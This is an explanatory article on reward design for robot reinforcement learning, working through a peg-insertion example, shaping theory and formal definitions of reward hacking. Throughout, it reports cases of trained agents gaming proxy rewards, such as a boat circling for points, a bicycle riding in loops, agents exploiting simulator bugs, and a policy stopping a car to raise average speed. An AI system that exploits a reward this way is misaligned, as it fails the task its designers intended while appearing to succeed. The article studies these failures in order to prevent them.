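# Reward specification in robot learning: hand-built geometric rewards, learned preferences and their combination

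## Rewards in robot learning and the peg-insertion example

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A person supplies a reward function, a rule that scores the machine's behaviour at each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the behaviour to increase the total score. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, count champion-level drone racing and the walking controllers of commercial four-legged robots among the method's real-world successes. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to push pegs into holes with a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm.

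Unlike chess, most jobs that people want robots to do have no built-in score, so somebody has to decide what the score should measure. This is called reward specification, and it matters because the score is the training algorithm's only information about the job.

### State, action, policy and return

Reinforcement learning divides a robot's activity into short steps. The state is the situation at a given step, including the positions of the arm and the parts and how fast they are moving. An action is the command the robot carries out next. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In current robots it is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. After each action, the state changes and the reward function gives a number, the reward for that step. One run from start to finish is an episode.

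In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the gripper already holds the peg when an episode begins. At each step, the policy receives 26 numbers describing the gripper's position and orientation relative to the hole, its velocity, the force at the fingertips and the previous command. It outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper. An insertion counts as a success when the peg reaches a prescribed depth and meets the alignment criteria.

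These 26 numbers don't cover the full state. The simulator also holds the true position of every part and the friction between them, and the reward formula uses the true positions. The policy has only an estimate of the hole's position, which may be off by a millimetre or more. Giving the reward more information than the policy is common in simulated training, and it gives the designer some freedom because the reward can depend on quantities that the real robot's sensors don't measure.

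The rewards of an episode add up to the return, which is the quantity that training tries to raise. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when an activity has no fixed end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as a guess at the chance that the activity stops at the next step. Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.995, which on that reading means a horizon of about 200 steps, or some 13 seconds at the 15 decisions a second that their policy makes on the real robot. If every episode has the same known length, γ can be 1, which makes the return the plain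 sum of the rewards.

Training starts from a policy that acts almost at random. The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes and records the results. For each action, it compares the return that followed with the return the policy usually gets from that state, which a second network, the critic, typically estimates. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with better-than-usual returns more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in *InsertAnything*, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

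The reward is the only source of information about the goal in this loop. Nothing in the loop checks whether the peg is in the hole unless the reward function does. If a behaviour raises the return, training makes it more frequent, whether or not the designer intended it.

PPO is a policy-gradient method, a type that improves a policy in small steps. Murphy reports that these methods converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, so the robot may miss a much better behaviour. A designer therefore has to consider both which behaviours score well and whether an untrained robot can learn them.

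### Sparse and dense reward

The most obvious reward for a task with a clear end depends only on whether the robot succeeds. In the sparse baseline of *RDA* (2026), a system that designs rewards automatically, the robot receives 1 when it completes the task and 0 otherwise. *Support2Sim* (2026) uses a stricter version for a set of pick-and-place tasks, giving 1 only if the task is complete at the final step of the episode and 0 at every earlier step.

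A sparse reward is easy to write and agree on but hard to learn from. A gripper that moves at random will almost never put a peg into a close-fitting hole. Every failed episode returns 0, so an attempt that brought the peg within a millimetre of the hole scores the same as one that waved it in the air. Training relies on differences between returns, and here there are none. Suppose, for illustration, that one random episode in 10,000 succeeded and that each lasted 20 seconds. The robot would need about 55 hours of continuous attempts, on average, to get its first reward, and a single success gives little information about how to change the policy.

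On a physical robot, those hours also wear out parts and break things. Tang and colleagues describe trial and error in the physical world as often inefficient, unsafe, or both. Attempts in simulation take far fewer resources, though they still take some, and a simulated robot, like a real one, can go through all its training without a success.

The usual solution is dense reward, which gives a graded score at most or all steps, so a near miss scores higher than a wild one. In *Support2Sim*, the dense reward for the same tasks and training settings rises as the robot approaches the object, lines up, grasps, lifts, carries the object over the goal and lets go. Engineers call adding such intermediate rewards "reward shaping".

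Published rewards for peg insertion mostly follow this pattern. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the error in the peg's position and orientation at each step, turns it into a reward that grows as the error shrinks, and adds a sparse reward once both errors fall below a threshold. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses only the distance d from the peg tip to the insertion goal. Its reward at each step is

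r = 10 (1 − tanh(45d)) + 60 if the peg is in.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so the first term is close to 0 when the tip is far from the goal and approaches 10 as the tip reaches it. The 60 is the reward for actual success.

*Rainbow Deep Q-Learning with Kinematics-Aware Design* (2026), which also concerns insertion, explicitly separates these roles. Its large bonuses for a completed insertion make completion the goal, while the distance and progress terms indicate which direction is better from any position. The other common argument for dense terms is sample efficiency, meaning that a policy needs less experience to become competent. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks for robots in space, gives this as the reason for its composite rewards.

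*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that many recent projects in robot reinforcement learning rely on sparse outcome rewards alone, even as interest in denser ones continues. Dense reward is also not the only way to help a policy reach success. *Support2Sim* begins 40% of its training episodes partway through the task, with the hand already above the object, gripping it, or holding it over the goal. Some insertion work starts from human demonstrations. These methods help most when someone can set up the intermediate states or demonstrate the task. For a policy learning a real contact task from scratch, some form of dense reward still seems to be the default.

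*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the choice of reward as a trade-off. A completion flag can match what the designer wants but be too sparse to learn from, while a reward with many intermediate terms can be easy to learn from but match the designer's goal less well.

### The intended task and the proxy reward

The intended task is what the designer or operator wants done, including how it should be done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the robot and judges its behaviour. The proxy reward is the reward function used to train the robot, which stands in for the intended task and is supposed to match it.

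Theoretical work often expresses the first of these as a function too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) posits a true reward that captures the designer's preferences but is too complex to write down exactly, and treats the proxy as an approximation to it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes manual reward design as translating an ambiguous objective into a precise formula. Its example is a standard simulated walker, whose reward adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort. A person who asks for walking has a fairly definite picture in mind, with alternating legs and an upright body, but the formula includes very little of it.

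*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* deliberately restricts itself to rewards that depend only on the outcome. That is too narrow for most work with robots, where how the robot does the task also matters. An operator who watches two arms seat the same peg may well prefer the one that did not scrape the rim. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) asks that a reward reflect preferences over trajectories, or whole courses of behaviour. The human raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separately scored whether the robot achieved the task and, for all but one group of tasks, whether it did so in the way they expected.

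Designers mostly arrive at a proxy reward by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, watch the result and revise. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) formalises this habit by assuming that a designer who knows the true reward only implicitly will tend to pick a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment. If this is roughly right, the designer's choice is evidence in favour of the proxy, but only for the situations the designer observed.

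*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same point in its definition of a proxy, which is a reward that correlates with the true reward across the states and actions produced by some ordinary baseline policy. In states the baseline rarely or never visits, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Training searches for behaviour that the baseline does not show, so it can lead the policy into those states. The policy can then raise its proxy reward while failing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking.

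The reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what this would mean when a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning, and it allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. The hypothesis is less pressing for someone training a robot, because even if a perfect reward function exists for every task, people may not be able to write it down.

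### A peg, a post and a table

An invented example makes these terms concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no real robot.

A narrow post, 40 mm tall, stands on a table. A hole 40 mm deep runs down its middle, so the bottom of the hole is level with the table top. The robot holds a peg, and the intended task is to put it all the way into the hole. If asked, the operator would add that the robot should not hit the post or ram the peg against the rim.

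The proxy reward at each step is the negative of the straight-line distance, in millimetres, from the tip of the peg to the bottom of the hole. The distance is measured as if the post were not there.

| Where the peg tip is | Distance to the bottom of the hole | Reward for one step |
|---|---|---|
| At the mouth of the hole | 40 mm | −40 |
| Resting on the table beside the post | 20 mm | −20 |
| At the bottom of the hole | 0 mm | 0 |

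An episode lasts 100 steps and there is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the 100 rewards. The highest possible return is 0. A robot that holds the tip at the mouth of the hole for the whole episode gets −4,000. One that starts at the mouth and lowers the peg by 2 mm a step reaches the bottom at the twentieth step with a total of −380, then gets 0 for each of the remaining 80 steps.

This is a dense reward. Each millimetre closer adds one point at the next step, so the policy can start learning well before its first insertion. A sparse reward for the same job would be 1 if the tip is at the bottom of the hole at the last step and 0 otherwise. The dense formula is cruder than the ones in real use, but it measures the same thing as the distance term in *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*. It does not account for force, speed,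 or the post.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists hand-written formulas, geometric computation and human preferences among the established sources of robot rewards. A hybrid reward combines several terms in one function. The geometric scaffold is the hand-written term, computed from positions, distances, angles and contacts. In the peg-insertion example, it is the distance formula. The learned preference term comes from a reward model, usually a neural network, trained to predict which of two recorded behaviours an operator will prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this approach to short segments of behaviour. The safety penalty is a negative reward for an unsafe event or state, such as a collision, excessive force or too little clearance.

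## How hand-built rewards pay for unintended behaviour

The distance reward in the peg example gives its highest return to a robot that seats the peg straight away. Training on this reward can still produce a robot that rests the peg on the table beside the post and leaves it there.

### Parking beside the post

Suppose the robot has two options in a 100-step episode, and ignore the time it takes to get into position. It can park, resting the tip on the table 20 mm from the bottom of the hole. That earns −20 a step, or −2,000 in total. Or it can attempt an insertion. An attempt starts with 10 steps at the mouth of the hole, at −40 a step, while the robot lines up the peg. With probability p the peg then drops to the bottom, where it earns 0 for the other 90 steps. Otherwise it stays at the mouth and the robot loses another 3,600 points. The expected return of an attempt is therefore

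−400 − 3,600(1 − p).

| Chance of seating the peg (p) | Expected return of an attempt | Return of parking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4,000 | −2,000 |
| 25% | −3,100 | −2,000 |
| 50% | −2,200 | −2,000 |
| 60% | −1,840 | −2,000 |
| 80% | −1,120 | −2,000 |
| 100% | −400 | −2,000 |

The options have equal expected reward at p = 5/9, or about 56%. This reward therefore ranks a robot that inserts the peg in half of its attempts below one that never tries, a ranking few operators would agree with.

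Parking is a shortcut, a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. It earns 2,000 points more than waiting at the mouth of the hole, although neither puts the peg in. The literature has no settled name for the reward that a hand-built function gives for shortcuts, but "shortcut leakage" is a convenient one.

An untrained robot has a p close to zero, so parking looks much better at first. The geometry then makes it hard for the robot to stop parking. To get from the table to the hole, the tip has to rise 40 mm beside the post, which puts it about 45 mm from the bottom of the hole. The climb more than doubles the penalty per step, and only the final descent makes up for it.

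Training also changes how often the robot tries. Let q be the share of episodes in which it attempts an insertion. Its average return is

J = q(3,600p − 4,000) − 2,000(1 − q).

The slope of J with respect to q, the share of episodes in which the robot attempts an insertion, is 3,600p − 2,000. This is negative while p, the success rate of those attempts, is below 56%, so training makes attempts rarer. The slope with respect to p is 3,600q, which falls from 1,800 when the robot attempts an insertion in half its episodes to 36 when it does so in one in a hundred, because a robot that rarely tries gets little practice. If p passes 56% before the robot all but stops trying, training then makes insertions both more frequent and more reliable; otherwise the robot settles on parking.

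### Learning traps and wrong optima

Parking here is a learning trap, meaning that the best policy under the proxy reward is the intended one but training stops short of it. Other rewards have a wrong optimum, where the policy with the highest return is itself a shortcut. Demonstrations, easier starting positions or a better search can get a robot out of a learning trap without changing the reward. If the optimum is wrong, the designer has to change the reward, because better training only makes the robot better at the shortcut.

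In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. While they were designing the reward, one agent held the brick but did not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

Their later experiments suggest that much of this kind of failure comes from the learning process. One version of the reward gave 0.25 for holding the first brick up and 1 for a finished stack. Starting with both bricks on the table, the arm slowly learned to grasp but got no further. When some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper, the same reward produced some controllers that completed the stack. When episodes started from states along a trained controller's path, a reward for the finished stack alone was enough.

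A designer can often tell a trap from a wrong optimum by comparing the trained robot's score under the proxy reward with that of the intended behaviour. If a demonstrated insertion scores −400 and the trained robot scores −2,000, the robot is in a trap, because training has failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour. If the trained robot outscores a good demonstration, the reward is misspecified. This check needs a demonstration, or at least a scripted version of the task in simulation.

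Whether parking is a trap or a wrong optimum depends on the robot as well as the reward formula. If the robot's estimate of the hole's position is so poor that no policy can seat the peg more than half the time, parking is the highest-reward policy available to it, and therefore a wrong optimum.

Discounting can have the same effect. With γ at 0.99, the break-even point moves from 56% to about 59%. With γ at 0.9, parking returns −200, while an insertion attempt that never fails returns about −260, because lining up lowers the reward at first and the benefit comes later. Parking has a higher return than even this never-failing attempt for any γ below about 0.93. An engineer who lowers γ to make training more stable could therefore change which behaviour has the higher return without touching the reward function.

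### Routes by which reward leaks

The peg formula can reward unintended behaviour because it measures distance in a straight line through the wall of the post. Published cases show several other ways that hand-built rewards can do this, though most of these cases come from simulations and games, and some of the best known are old.

A reward based on position depends on which point is measured, and the robot may be able to move that point without doing the job. In another of Popov and colleagues' early designs, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't explain the geometry, but tipping a brick raises one side, so a badly chosen point can go up while the brick is still on the table. The reward in their main experiments counted a grasp only when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, a height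 it could reach only in the gripper. They also found that some grasps satisfied the reward but left the brick in a position from which the arm couldn't stack it.

A robot can exploit a reward for progress by moving in loops if it isn't penalised for moving back. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with radius R brings the bicycle about 2R closer and then takes it 2R further away. Rewarding only the approach gives the bicycle credit for 40 to 100 metres of progress on every lap, without limit. Penalising the retreat at the same rate would reduce the total reward for a full lap to zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

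In 2004, a physical Lego Mindstorms robot that was meant to follow a marked path learned to drive along the first straight stretch again and again. It had no reverse command, so it alternated its other moves to zigzag slowly backwards. Its designers then added a reward for the forward action itself.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known reward loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

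Comparing the agent with human players in effect applies the demonstration check, and the result suggests that the reward has the wrong optimum. DeepMind (2020) also interprets the case as one where a shaping reward changed the optimal policy.

A smooth reward guides a robot from far away by increasing as it nears the goal, but it also rewards a robot that never gets there. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured this on a simulated cart that starts near position 0. The cart would receive a reward of 1 per step beyond position 12, but a wall blocks the way. A smaller reward of 0.3 per step is within reach in the opposite direction.

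The reward falls off gradually at the edges of both regions, so a cart stuck against a wall at position 10 still receives 0.018 per step. Over an 80-step episode, excluding the steps taken to reach the wall, this totalled 0.94. Random movement averaged 0.53, and a controller that took the wall into account received 17.77.

Aguilar Martín then sharpened the edges of the reward. The stuck cart's return fell from 0.94 to at most 0.0024, while the return of the controller that allowed for the wall fell only from 17.77 to 17.76. In a similar test on a pendulum with a hard stop, narrowing both reward regions also removed most of the reward from random movement, so Aguilar Martín ran another version that narrowed only the unreachable region.

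This is clear evidence of where the leaked reward came from, but weaker evidence about training. The cart's controller was a planner, which tries out sequences of actions in a model and picks the best, so it could detect a sharp-edged reward well before reaching it. A policy that learns by trial and error can't look ahead this way and might lose the guidance it needs with such a reward.

Sharpening the reward didn't free the cart either. The planner still drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because its model left out the wall and predicted that the cart would coast through to the large reward. The reward's tail gave the cart reward while it was stuck, but the cart got stuck because of the faulty model.

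Simulators used for training have the same weakness. If a simulator let the peg pass through the side of the post, a robot could slide it 20 mm from its parking spot and collect the full reward for insertion. On a real table, the same policy would push the peg against the post. In 2018, a bug in OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks, could lead a robot meant to move a block on a table to move the table instead.

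In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report another such bug in the Atari game Riverraid. They rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which scored very well. The reward formula may describe the task well enough here, but the agent exploits a difference between the simulated world and the real one, so a designer who checks only the formula won't find the fault.

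Finally, a reward can favour unintended behaviour when its terms are each reasonable but weighted wrongly. If the peg reward also includes a penalty for contact force, and a normal insertion loses more than 1,600 points to it while parking loses almost none, parking scores higher than even a flawless insertion.

*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tests a weight of this sort on a Franka robot arm and on the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint. The reward is a base term r₀ minus a weight β times v², the sum of the squared joint speeds. Training worked at low values of β and failed elsewhere in the sweep. The researchers then capped the penalty:

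r = r₀ − β × min(v², 4).

A squared penalty has no upper limit, so a robot that moves wildly early in training can receive enormous negative rewards. According to the paper, capping them shrinks the extremes of the return and the critic's error. In experiments with five random seeds per setting, the cap restored much of the performance where the original reward had failed and left the successful settings unaffected. This suggests that at least part of the failure was a learning problem, and not just the robot correctly preferring to stay still. The experiments also indicated that these stabilization tasks didn't need the speed penalty.

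### What counts as reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" for nearly all of these cases, but the formal definitions disagree about some of them, including the parked peg.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it through pairs of policies. Write J for a policy's expected return. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

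J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy return and makes the true return worse. If the true reward is the success rate, the peg reward is hackable even though its optimum is correct. A policy that seats the peg 30% of the time has a higher success rate than parking, but its proxy return is −2,920, below parking's −2,000. Skalse and colleagues chose a broad definition because training often ends at policies that aren't optimal, and a guarantee that covers only the optimum wouldn't apply to them.

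However, almost every proxy fails the test. If the set includes all policies that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore defines one direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

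Smaller sets of policies leave more room for unhackable rewards, as Skalse and colleagues show with a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the owner values each clean room at 1, a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which the owner would prefer.

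Imprecise weights can be harmless too. If three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never reverses the owner's preference. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same reward does reverse it, because the robot gets more reward for the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for the third. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pair of rewards exists. But a designer normally doesn't know the true values, so this is hard to use as a check.

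Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and for the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on these proxies and scored them with a true reward that the agents never received. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour also changed suddenly.

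One of the sudden changes happened on a simulated highway. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy used average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from the ramp by slightly slowing the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway outnumbered the one on the ramp and no longer had to make room for it. The stopped car made no progress on its commute.

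Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three groups. Misweighting gives the right terms the wrong importance. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture the right concept, such as speed in place of commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area. True reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. These proportions are only suggestive, because the nine cases were hand-picked and none involved a robot arm. In this sample, though, measuring the wrong quantity, as the peg reward does, lowered true reward more often than misweighting did.

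Whether the parked peg counts as hacking under this approach depends on what a more capable robot does. If the added capability gets it past the 56% mark, proxy return and success rise together and the problem disappears. If the optimum is wrong, a more capable robot takes the shortcut more reliably. Pan and colleagues' test is therefore better at finding wrong optima than learning traps, while the definition used by Skalse and colleagues covers both without distinguishing them.

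For the peg, the result of the correlation test in *Correlated Proxies* depends on the baseline policy. If the baseline sometimes seats the peg, the steps with the peg in place have the highest distance reward and are also the only successes, so the correlation is positive. If it never seats the peg, success never varies and the correlation is undefined. Even a strong correlation gives limited protection. In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, hacking occurred although the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

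Two works from 2026 define reward hacking differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* says that hacking occurs when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some state and action. This definition is hard to apply to hand-built rewards because it depends on their scale. Adding 1,000 points to every step of the peg reward would make it exceed the success score everywhere, but in episodes of fixed length the robot's behaviour wouldn't change. The definition also covers states that no trained policy visits, although the paper's separate measure of misalignment weights the gap by how often the policy visits each state.

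*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mainly about language models, distinguishes reward misspecification from reward hacking. A reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of preference. Hacking happens when optimisation shifts behaviour towards outputs that score better on the proxy and worse on the true objective. On this view, a robot that gives up 30% success to park has hacked its reward. A robot that never seated a peg has a misspecified reward and poor training, but this isn't hacking because it had no success to lose.

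This last distinction seems the most useful for someone building a robot, since it separates what the designer can inspect before training from what they have to watch during it. Under the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, nearly every practical reward has the flaw, but the definition can't be used to predict which flaws will show up in a given training run.

### How people write rewards

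Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience design rewards this way in one-hour sessions. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities.

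The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls blocking some of the paths. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

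Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by calculating its optimal policy directly and comparing that policy's performance with the best possible. This check doesn't depend on a training algorithm, so a failure means the reward itself favours the wrong policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that didn't describe the task in every layout.

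The usual cause was that participants ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a number to match, which is a natural way to think about rewards. This happened in 83% of the sessions. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. The optimal policy for that reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, receiving 0.3 a step, even though the ranking sounds sensible. As in the parking problem, small, steady rewards add up to more than the agent would get by going to the goal. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

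Almost all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain score. Participants tried about four rewards each, and more attempts didn't reliably lead to a better one. For the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward they had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 over training with one of the algorithms, while the submitted reward scored 1,031.

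Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because the participant had tuned the reward to one learner. The 68% figure is a fairly generous measure of overfitting, since it counts a loss under any one of three algorithms. The result also comes from a single toy task done under time pressure. Robot designers have more time and can watch their robots, but their rewards usually contain many more than four numbers, any of which could be wrong.

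A larger computer experiment supports the same point without human participants. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the real task. Changing the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate reshuffled the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order. Agents trained on one reward spent between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training when γ was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when γ was 0.8.

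They advise defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a version the designer can tune to help the algorithm learn. For the peg, the fixed statement could be the success rate, and a parked robot would then score zero however high its distance reward was.

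## Building rewards from distance, alignment and stages

Designers usually tune a reward built from geometric terms, and most such rewards use the same few kinds of term. In peg insertion, the choice of terms and the way they interact determine whether a peg parked elsewhere scores higher than one at the mouth of the hole.

### Distance terms and keypoints

The simplest scaffold is a distance plus a bonus for finishing. Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, trained a single model on up to 90 different pairs of parts in simulation. They took their reward unchanged from earlier assembly work:

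r = penetration factor × (−distance to goal + imitation + success)

The imitation term rewards the robot for following a small set of demonstrations, made by taking the parts apart in simulation and reversing the motion. The penetration factor is meant to reduce the reward on the rare steps when the simulator wrongly lets the two parts overlap. A multiplier works as a penalty only if the sum in brackets is positive, because shrinking a negative sum toward zero raises it. The paper omits the constants that balance the terms, so its totals may well be positive, but anyone reusing the formula would need to check. For each new pair of parts, the distance term needs only the position at which the plug counts as fully inserted.

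The distance between two points does not measure orientation, so a peg can have its tip in the right place and still lean. Keypoint rewards compare several points on the peg with their target positions when the peg is seated. Ma and colleagues tested a version that averaged the distances for four points spread over 150 mm along the insertion axis. Tilting the peg moves some of these points away from their targets, but turning it about its own axis moves none of them, so a hexagonal or L-shaped peg needs a separate term for that angle, called yaw.

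The designer then has to turn the distance into a score. Most of the formulas here use a curve that levels off far from the goal, and a single curve forces a compromise. A wide curve hardly distinguishes an error of 1 mm from one of 2 mm, while a narrow one is almost flat at the distances where the robot starts. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *ConCent*, add two curves together:

r = A_far × exp(−d/σ_far) + A_near × exp(−d/σ_near)

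In one of their insertion rewards, σ_far is 100 mm and σ_near is 10 mm. If both amplitudes (the A values) are 1, moving from 100 mm to 99 mm adds about 0.004 to the reward, nearly all of it from the far term. Moving from 5 mm to 4 mm adds about 0.07, mostly from the near term. The engineer has to know roughly how far away the robot starts and how tight the fit is to choose the two scales.

None of this helps when the peg is parked on the table. Its tip is still closer to the bottom of the hole there than it would be at the mouth, so any reward that falls as this distance grows will wrongly rank the table position higher.

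### Paying for progress

The distance reward also pays for position at every step, so the robot can go on collecting reward by staying where it is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed an alternative that pays only for changes of position. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds this to the task reward at each step:

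F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use a robot footballer to show what goes wrong without this form. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring, it can collect more reward from touching the ball repeatedly than from scoring goals. Suppose instead that Φ is 1 when the robot has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, with no discounting. The robot then gains 1 when it wins the ball and loses 1 when it gives the ball up, so doing this repeatedly earns nothing overall.

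The general reason is that the sum of these rewards telescopes. With γ at 1, three steps give

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, and the same cancellation over T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The robot can't change its starting state, so if the final term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start and can't change which policy is best.

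Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, so only this form is guaranteed to preserve it when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that weren't differences of potentials.

Suppose Φ is the negative of the distance in millimetres from the peg's tip to the bottom of the hole, and γ is 1. The tip starts directly above the hole, 100 mm from the bottom.

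| How the episode ends | Final potential | Total shaping reward | Total if the potential is set to 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked on the table | −20 | 80 | 100 |
| Failed attempt, tip at the mouth | −40 | 60 | 100 |
| Peg seated | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The third column still favours parking over a failed attempt by 20 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which needs the final term to be the same for every policy. An episode that stops after 100 steps, wherever the peg is, breaks that condition. Treating the potential as zero once the episode is over restores it. The last step then adds 20 points for the parked robot and 40 for the failed attempt. The robot that ended furthest away gets the most because the addition makes up for the reward it missed on the way. The task reward alone now decides the ranking.

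The uncorrected version matters less as the task reward grows. If seating the peg earns R, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected total of 60 + p(40 + R), against 80 for parking. The two are equal at p = 20/(40 + R), so the robot needs a success rate of about 49% for trying to be worthwhile when R is 1, but only about 2% when R is 1,000. Once the designer sets the final potential to zero, an attempt returns 100 + pR against 100 for parking, so trying is better at any success rate above zero, compared with the 56% required under the per-step distance reward.

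Discounting gives the robot points for doing nothing, but they don't make one resting place more rewarding than the other. With γ at 0.99, a peg parked on the table gets 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 points a step, and a peg waiting at the mouth gets 0.4. If the episode never ended, a robot that jumped straight to the table would get 80.2 points for the jump and a discounted total of 19.8 for staying there. One that jumped to the mouth would get 60.4 and then 39.6, which also adds up to 100.

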